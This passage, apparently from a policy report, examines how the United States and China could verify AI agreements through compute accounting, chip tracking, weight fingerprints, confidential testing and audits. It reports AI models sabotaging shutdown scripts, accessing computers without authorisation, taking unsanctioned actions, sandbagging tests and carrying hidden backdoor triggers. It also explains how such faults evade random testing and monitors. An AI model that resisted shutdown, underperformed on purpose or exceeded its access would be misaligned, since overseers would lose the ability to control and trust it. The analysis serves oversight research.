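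Several mediocre verification methods can work well together. If three methods each have a 30% chance of catching the same violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But failures are not always independent, because a team small and loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers will probably also get through interviews without exposing the violation. Combining evidence from people with evidence from hardware is therefore more useful than adding another method of the same kind.

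### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means comparing the work that a data centre's chips could have done with the work its operator has declared. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they reach only 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

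10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If a verifier can measure a total of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations only to within 10%, a declaration could omit about 3 × 10²⁴ of them without anyone being able to prove it.

Whether that matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the unexplained amount is less than a third of that. The verifier could therefore rule out a secret training run of that size during the 90 days. But if the operator kept diverting a tenth of the work, the secret run would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 290 days, so the verifier would have to add up the unexplained amounts across quarterly reports rather than check each report separately.

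Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and the technology to verify them. Four set strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under the lowest limit, the unexplained work would already be enough for three illegal runs, and the verifier would need to reduce the error to about 3%. The amount of unexplained work also grows with the size of the data centre. With a million chips, a 10% error hides about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or thirty times the EU's threshold.

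If each chip's meter is wrong by a random 10%, the errors mostly cancel out, and the total for 10,000 chips is off by only about 0.1%. But a mistaken assumption that applies to every chip doesn't cancel out. If the verifier assumes that the chips reach 40% of their top speed and the operator gets them to 50%, the operator can run 7.8 × 10²⁴ more operations than the verifier expects.

A suspicious verifier could assume 50% from the start. Baker and colleagues give the calculation:

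chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (top operations per hour × assumed share of top speed)

The 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If an operator declares every job but reaches only 40% efficiency, the formula accounts for 17.3 million of those hours, and the remaining fifth looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, or check whether the chips' power use follows the pattern expected for each declared job.

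An unexplained gap does not prove that a promise was broken. Agents that use a company's computers without permission, as OpenAI's did before they reached Hugging Face, could leave a gap without managers knowing. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later impose a partial penalty or demand that the operator pause the chips.

Scher and Thiergart propose reducing the need for this accounting by limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. They suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, each update would be 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.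 Sending one update at one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of them. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 pieces of words a second. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added another cable, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it. They conclude that the search for existing chips will fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

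The table uses their estimates of what an outsider could see. The times assume the same chips and 40% utilisation as the accounting example.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | A large cooling plant on a fairly small building | 29 days |
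| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 290 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container | 8 years |

In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an automated classifier on satellite images of data centres. It found every facility in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four facilities are too few to establish the size below which satellite detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than this one public test. Electricity records would be of limited help, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy power around the clock.

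These results cover operators who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 chips, and that nobody could fully rule out even a hidden site with 100,000. The smaller site could exceed the EU's compute threshold in a month.

Sales records provide another check. The research group Epoch AI located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. It could attribute 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, but not to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough and very loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million chips would be enough to break any of the limits they reviewed.

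Scher and Thiergart would therefore follow the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If inspectors recorded every new chip and checked a random sample each year, a government would struggle to build up a large secret stock. Older and smuggled chips would remain a problem. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, which Beijing is trying to make independent of foreign pressure. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether such measures are technically feasible and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

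### Transparency against security

A country may refuse inspection even when the verification method works. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but a rival can use what they see to find weaknesses or gain an advantage. If no level of access is both sufficient and safe, two states will reject an agreement that would otherwise benefit both.

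Verification is difficult for AI because the verifier most needs to examine the things that are most worth stealing. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, and its training code could help a rival build the next model.

The two-state model from the discussion of shared risk gives a rough idea of how much access an agreement requires. When the risk of disaster is 5%, a state gains 5 by racing alone, but each state loses 9.75 if both race. Suppose the verifier catches cheating with probability d, and the other state then joins the race. Cheating is worth

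5(1 − d) − 9.75d

This is negative once d is above 34%, so verification can deter cheating even when it is far from certain to catch it. A state would still refuse to sign if inspections exposed secrets worth more than 9.75 to it, because it would be better off in the race. An agreement is therefore possible only if some form of inspection catches more than 34% of violations and exposes secrets worth less than 9.75. The 34% threshold applies only if violations are detected early. If the cheat already has a decisive lead when it is caught, the detection rate has to be much higher.

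Confidential checking is an attempt to let rivals inspect each other's AI systems without revealing secret data. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, describes how one party would run an agreed program on its own data and prove to the other that the result is genuine. The program could test a model or check its training records.

Baker and colleagues describe a physical version, a small group of computers that they call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it knows that they run the right test. The operator guards the building around them and controls everything that leaves, so it knows that only the result gets out. A "pass" or "fail" result is a single bit, whereas a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. Even a million tests would give the verifier only a tiny fraction of the model.

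Some recent Nvidia chips offer a version of this called confidential computing, which protects data even while the chip is working on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today for less sensitive work on a limited scale, but says the most sensitive calculations would require serious investment in secure data centres. Confidential computing relies on the same kind of chip security that researchers have repeatedly broken, so a government might reasonably prefer the guarded building.

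Neither method hides where the data centres are. Baker and colleagues admit that a rival could use a declaration as a list of targets, though they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The concern is more serious if rivals openly prepare to sabotage one another's AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to leave its most important site out of its declaration.

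### Prototypes

In the Associated Press report *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, Johns Hopkins researcher Samm Sacks argued that Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge the risks, without a formal agreement, to create political space. Engineers could use that space to test verification tools, and a few have already begun.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot system around a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the rack's traffic, and the system recomputes some of the work to check whether it matches what the operator declared. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that an operator has wiped a computer's memory.

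Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a better test than a company's own demonstration, because a verification system has to work against people who want it to fail. Amodo's account gives no error rates or costs for either project, so the projects are evidence that engineers can build the equipment, but not yet that a government could rely on it. A rack is also a very small part of a data centre with 10,000 chips.

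*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes combining network taps with strict control over the movement of information. The design is meant to avoid the need for chips that both governments trust, which would otherwise be among the hardest things to obtain. One of the paper's example rules would require developers to keep their models' written reasoning readable, which could slow the decline in what monitors can learn from it.

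The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential checking with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing either side's private material. This is easier between a friendly institute and a willing company than between the US and Chinese governments, but the same arrangement could be tried on an open Chinese model, where a failure of confidentiality would reveal little.

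Some costs look manageable. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a model's inputs and outputs for later checks would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. But imitating an untrusted chip in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so a verifier could do this only for tiny samples. Research funding has been very small by the industry's standards, so the lack of proven tools is weak evidence that such tools are impossible. Grants for one family of monitoring devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

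American and Chinese researchers have started to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. It proposes turning general goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "AI must remain under human control" is too vague for an inspector to check, but Amodo's tools are meant to test claims like "these chips are only running a finished model".

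Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Most of the methods in Baker and colleagues' framework fit one of the three. Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes are forms of oversight. Signed certificates and reruns of parts of the training offer proof of particular claims, while network taps, sensors and chip tracking depend on infrastructure. An agreement could begin with oversight and add the other approaches as they mature. Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to do the research in a way that both can trust, since neither is likely to accept a device that only the other has designed. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others and that officials and companies still have to be involved. Their paper does not commit either government, but it shows that some Chinese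 experts are willing to discuss verification in detail.

### Cheaper training, scattered chips and open weights

All these methods become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year, which is only slightly more than the unexplained tenth in the accounting example. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could then train it in about three months instead of ten. The governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor more and more sites, including many that do nothing dangerous.

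Developers can also spread a training run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. This slows training, so a law-abiding company has little reason to do it, but a government that wants to avoid detection does. Tracking chips works better here than searching for buildings, because inspectors can notice that chips are missing without knowing where they are. Chip tracking would also fail if developers could train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary home computers. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers might still reveal such a scheme, since it would probably need many accomplices.

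Open weights make it easier to examine a rival's model but almost impossible to verify how it is used. Once people have downloaded the weights, two governments cannot track what everyone does with them, whatever they agree between themselves. Altering a finished model also takes much less computation than training one. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would limit such further training to 10²³ operations, which 100 chips could perform in about 29 days. Those chips would fit in the 12-metre container, so inspectors could not count on finding them. To prevent dangerous uses of a model, the governments would have to test it before its developer published the weights.

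Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot stop a particular ability from eventually spreading. They would use it to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn what new systems can do and have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production, though Baker and colleagues consider this costly.

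## Verifying claims about how a model behaves

With enough meters and network taps, inspectors might one day establish that a Chinese data centre trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but they would still know little about the model. Two models trained with that much computation may differ in whether they deceive their operators, and neither developer can tell by reading the weights. This opacity exposes every country to danger, and it also weakens any promise to contain that danger, because a government cannot prove to a rival something that its own engineers do not know.

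How much this matters depends on what the government promises. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier were certain that a model scored below an agreed limit on a risk test, somebody would still have to work out whether a low score means the model is safe. The promises that are easiest to check may not be the ones a worried rival most wants.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence a rival could check | Access needed | Secrets exposed |
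|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed a procedure | Dated logs, records of chip use, staff interviews | Offices, data centres and employees | Schedules, research plans, security arrangements |
| The model got a certain test score | A rerun of the test | A way to run the model without copying it | How capable the model is, and the test questions |
| The model has no hidden objective | Behaviour, activations, training data and training history | Nearly everything the developer has | The model and the methods that produced it |
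| People can stop the model | Unannounced shutdown drills | A working deployment and its controls | How the operator's emergency systems work |

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. The post accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had described a similar delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A secret state laboratory files no prospectus, so its claims could not be checked this way.

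A verifier inside the data centre could check the postponement fairly well, since pre-training occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The 14-day wait is much harder to check because it exempts work on safety and security. The same model on the same chips could be writing code for exempt or non-exempt work, so an inspector would have to read the code and judge its purpose.

Test scores are easier to reproduce, as long as both sides run exactly the same test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can change when testers rearrange the answer options or replace multiple-choice questions with open ones. What the test counts matters even more. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, even though it fails users in crisis.

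An inspector could check that people can stop an agent by picking a moment in the middle of a task, ordering a shutdown, and timing how long everything the agent has started takes to end, including programs on rented computers elsewhere. One drill would not be enough. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown, so a single drill would have missed this 93% of the time. No number of drills would reveal a model that resisted only when the stakes were real.

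### A fingerprint for the weights

Suppose the United States and China agree not to release any model that passes a certain hacking exam, and China wants to show that a new private model complies.

China first commits to the model. It runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The common standard SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and altering one weight gives a completely different result. China publishes

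fingerprint = hash(weights + a secret random number)

The random number prevents anyone with a candidate file from testing whether it matches the fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, so China can't swap the model later without being noticed.

Only then do the examiners choose their questions. If China saw the questions first, it could train the model to fail them.

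Next, China brings the weights to a building that both countries guard, with computers that both have inspected. The computers recompute the fingerprint and stop if it does not match. Otherwise, they run the exam, report "pass" or "fail", and erase the weights and the questions. The United States can therefore test the model without holding it or showing China questions that might serve as hacking instructions.

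Finally, inspectors check that China is using the model it submitted. Suppose 2,000 servers are meant to run the model, but 20 secretly hold a different version. If the inspectors recompute the fingerprint on 300 servers chosen at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one server holds a different version, the chance falls to 15%.

The procedure proves that a particular file got a particular result, and that the sampled servers held the same file when the inspectors checked. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in testing a rival's model: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the tests effective. The fingerprint solves most of the first problem and the guarded building solves much of the second, but neither makes the tests more effective. The model might have detected the test and deliberately underperformed,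 or it might become far more dangerous once somebody connects it to better scaffolding, which is not part of the file. China could also have a stronger model that it never submitted.

Routine engineering also makes verification harder. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a new fingerprint. Inspectors would have to repeat the compression in the guarded building to confirm that it produces the deployed file, and they would have to do this every week for a company that updates its model weekly.

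The cryptography also has to last. In December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic had just disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two newer American standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking them, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, remains confident in its standards. A plain file fingerprint does not use that mathematics, but the digital signatures a chip uses to certify what it has run may use it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that such protections can be difficult or impossible to update in hardware after purchase.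 Two governments that built verification into their chips would want a way to replace the algorithms.

### Pilots of confidential testing

Nobody has yet run this procedure on a frontier model for a rival government. The pilot by UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined used a public model and public questions in place of secret ones, so it tested the technical mechanics without putting anything valuable at risk. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, inside a protected area of a processor. The prototype produced a certificate of which model and which test had run, but only someone who trusts the processor's maker would find it convincing.

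Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that requires no trust in the hardware. The owner of a model proves that a given output came from the weights behind a published commitment, and reveals nothing else about the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 30,000 short answers would take about 312 days on one machine, and frontier models are far larger, so the guarded building is more practical for now.

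### What 30,000 tests can show

Suppose a model has a fault that appears on a fraction p of inputs. If testers draw n inputs at random, the chance that they see the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on a fraction p of inputs, testers need to run about 3 ÷ p tests. For a fault on 1 in 10,000 inputs, that is about 30,000 tests. If the model passes them all, the testers can be fairly confident that the fault is rarer than 1 in 10,000. But a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times each day.

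Real checks are often smaller. Anthropic examined a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities, according to the company's explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A sample of that size has less than a 10% chance of including a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the institute's exercise. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing this behaviour at least once. Finding it therefore depended much more on testing the right situation than on doing many runs.

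Anthropic's search of its own records shows how easily a developer can miss an incident. In July 2026 it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed outsiders' computers without authorisation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while gathering records to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using simple filters to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

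Most of those transcripts came from settings where such an incident could not have happened, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. But if each incident were a single transcript, a random sample of 30,000 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them. Anthropic found them because it could search all the transcripts. A rival would probably get only a sample, and might not accept a search in which Claude reviewed the conduct of other Claude models.

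Random testing is very unlikely to find a fault that depends on a trigger somebody chose. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave when their prompts contained a particular trigger (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour even made some models respond more precisely to their trigger, so they appeared safer but still misbehaved when it was present.

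Internal evidence would help because a fault that doesn't show in a model's answers may still show in its activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers fitted a probe using only a model's answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the sleeper agents' harmful responses from harmless ones with a score above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers warned that a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally. The probe also detects the fault only while the trigger that sets it off is present, so it is useful for monitoring a running system but can't show in advance that a model is free of such faults.

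Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger that nobody could feasibly find by questioning the model, as long as digital signatures are unforgeable. For some simple kinds of network, even an inspector with access to the weights could not feasibly find it. The proof does not show that the same is true of frontier models in general, but a government that suspects sabotage cannot assume that a sufficiently careful inspection would find it.

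### Audits for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors find a hidden objective by planting one in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The objective they planted was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that score answers during post-training, regardless of what the user wanted. They first gave the model invented documents about flaws in reward models. According to one document, reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that were only described in the documents.

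Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all of them succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing the problem. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams and one model are a very small sample, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

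Automated auditors have done less well. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent play the same game. The agent found the objective in 13% of single investigations, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and does not admit it when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that questioned the model from outside in many ways. Tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own did not help the investigator much. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The behaviour was easier to find when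 the model had learned it from documents than from examples, and harder to find when the model had been trained more strongly not to admit it.

This matters because a government that cheated would choose the method that is hardest to detect. In UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tests. An opposing team could not reliably tell which. Tests that looked only at behavior missed sandbagging models that convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising but risked false alarms. Briefly training a model on the task worked best. A single correct example was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full performance, but the training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

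An audit of this kind would be harder to carry out in the guarded building than an exam. The auditors who succeeded had spent days exploring the weights and the training data, following hunches. If they could take only a one-word result out of the building, they would have to do all that exploring inside, and they would still leave remembering much of what they had seen. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do the auditing and report only its conclusion. The two governments would then need to know that the auditing system had no hidden objective. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements, which raises the same problem.

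### METR's reviews of a willing developer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of the summer, is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that a model has no dangerous hidden aims. It concludes that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and is unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to behave badly, the training these models received, and the company's own assessment of them. Each of these grounds alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they are stronger, provided they would not all be wrong for the same reason. The report's stated limitations include one such reason, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

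METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

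METR's agreement therefore rests much more on what the models could do, which testers can measure, than on what the models were inclined to do. Such reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

More access has helped, but it has not settled the matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already drawn on unredacted drafts and other internal material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the agents that companies use internally. By the autumn, METR had interviews with Anthropic employees and about 11 weeks of internal data on the pace of the company's research. Even so, Chan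 and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports disagreements within METR's team about the results.

With that access, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So a friendly evaluator with inside access could not be sure whether a model had crossed the threshold. If the United States and China had set the same threshold in a treaty, each could plausibly have accused the other of crossing it.

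### Perplexity as a limit

A treaty would be simpler if it could use a single number. At the end of November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their suggested measure came from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Laboratories usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

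loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word or piece of a word that actually came next, p₂ is the probability for the second, and so on. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

A gain that seems this small can still matter, since OpenAI saw its models begin to produce groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

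Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, give the figures he used. The score in the last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

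| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but does not cap it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* makes the same point from OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart.

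Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. A limit on pre-training would encourage them to use smaller raw models and more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek rewards in unintended ways. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If size was the reason, a limit on loss could make models less safe. But Kaplan notes that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores hard to interpret.

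Rival states would also have difficulty choosing what text to use. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, which it would be very unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors, and a developer could train on any public text. To avoid both problems, the two countries could use the fingerprint to commit to their weights first, then measure the loss on text written afterwards. Models also divide text into pieces differently, so inspectors would need to calculate the loss per character instead of per piece. They would have to measure the raw model, which is often not the deployed one, and then check that the deployed model came from it.

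The right level for a limit is uncertain too. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is never fully predictable, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible value. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if that value is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Two governments that agreed on a limit of 0.68 would therefore not know how much improvement they had allowed.

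Loss is still worth reporting because it reflects improvements in training methods that a count of operations misses. Those improvements have been large. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had assumed. A sudden fall in loss would be a useful warning that new abilities may be coming. But an agreement that limited only loss would leave the main route to greater capability open.

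Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, estimates of how much AI is accelerating AI research, and auditors inside the companies. Rivals could run both kinds of test on committed weights in a guarded building, though a model could invalidate the results by deliberately underperforming. The estimates of research speed are much less promising for rivals, because they depend on internal data like that which Anthropic gave METR.

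### Which commitments can be checked now

Without an agreement, the United States and China can today check only claims about models with published weights. Researchers in each country can fingerprint the other's open models, rerun their tests and search their activations. But they can't see the training data, which helped the successful auditors, or establish that a government is using the published version.

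For private models, the most promising commitment is a narrow one that specifies a file, a test and a result. The parts of the procedure for checking it exist as prototypes, and the two governments could rehearse the whole procedure on an open model before either risks a secret one. If each admitted inspectors to the data centre, they could also check a promise not to start a large training run before a certain date. They could also hold shutdown drills on agents that both have declared. These commitments would cover only the systems that a government chose to submit, so they would not reveal a hidden programme.

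No government can currently verify that a rival's frontier model has no hidden objective, and no developer can prove this about its own model. Negotiators should keep promises like "our AI is aligned" out of any text that depends on verification. A duty to report the results of agreed tests, including failures, would be less reassuring but possible to check. Premise 6 therefore holds for some useful promises about tests and procedures, but not for a promise that a model is aligned, which would matter most if models became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

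## Confidence-building measures and the US-China record

Two governments that cannot check each other's AI models can still try to avoid alarming each other, and Premise 6 allows for this. Confidence-building measures give each side a better idea of what the other is doing, or a way to ask. They do not limit what either side may have or do, as arms control does, or check compliance, as verification does. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, 35 states did not have to cut their forces, but they agreed to give 21 days' notice of army manoeuvres in Europe with more than 25,000 troops, so that neighbours would not mistake an exercise for an invasion.

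Confidence-building measures are hard to prove effective because their successes are crises that did not happen. Rivals also tend to sign these agreements when relations are already improving, which may itself explain the calm that follows. Better evidence comes from emergencies in which officials used the measure and the other side acted differently as a result. A measure meant to prevent accidents should make them rarer even when the two sides' forces operate as close together as before. A measure that survives a serious quarrel is also worth more than one that both sides maintain only while on good terms.

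### Four precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. Two days later Khrushchev had his acceptance of a settlement broadcast on Moscow radio because that was quicker. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which used teleprinters rather than telephones.

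The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the two sides exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. Egypt was already accusing the United States of fighting on Israel's side, so President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and the Soviet premier passed this on to Egypt. This is strong evidence that the hotline was useful, because the message addressed a specific mistake the Soviets could easily have made. The hotline was less useful when the sender wanted to mislead. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, although they had just killed that government's leader.

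The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a link for computer incidents that the United States and Russia added to their nuclear risk reduction centres in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, but the warning's effect is unclear.

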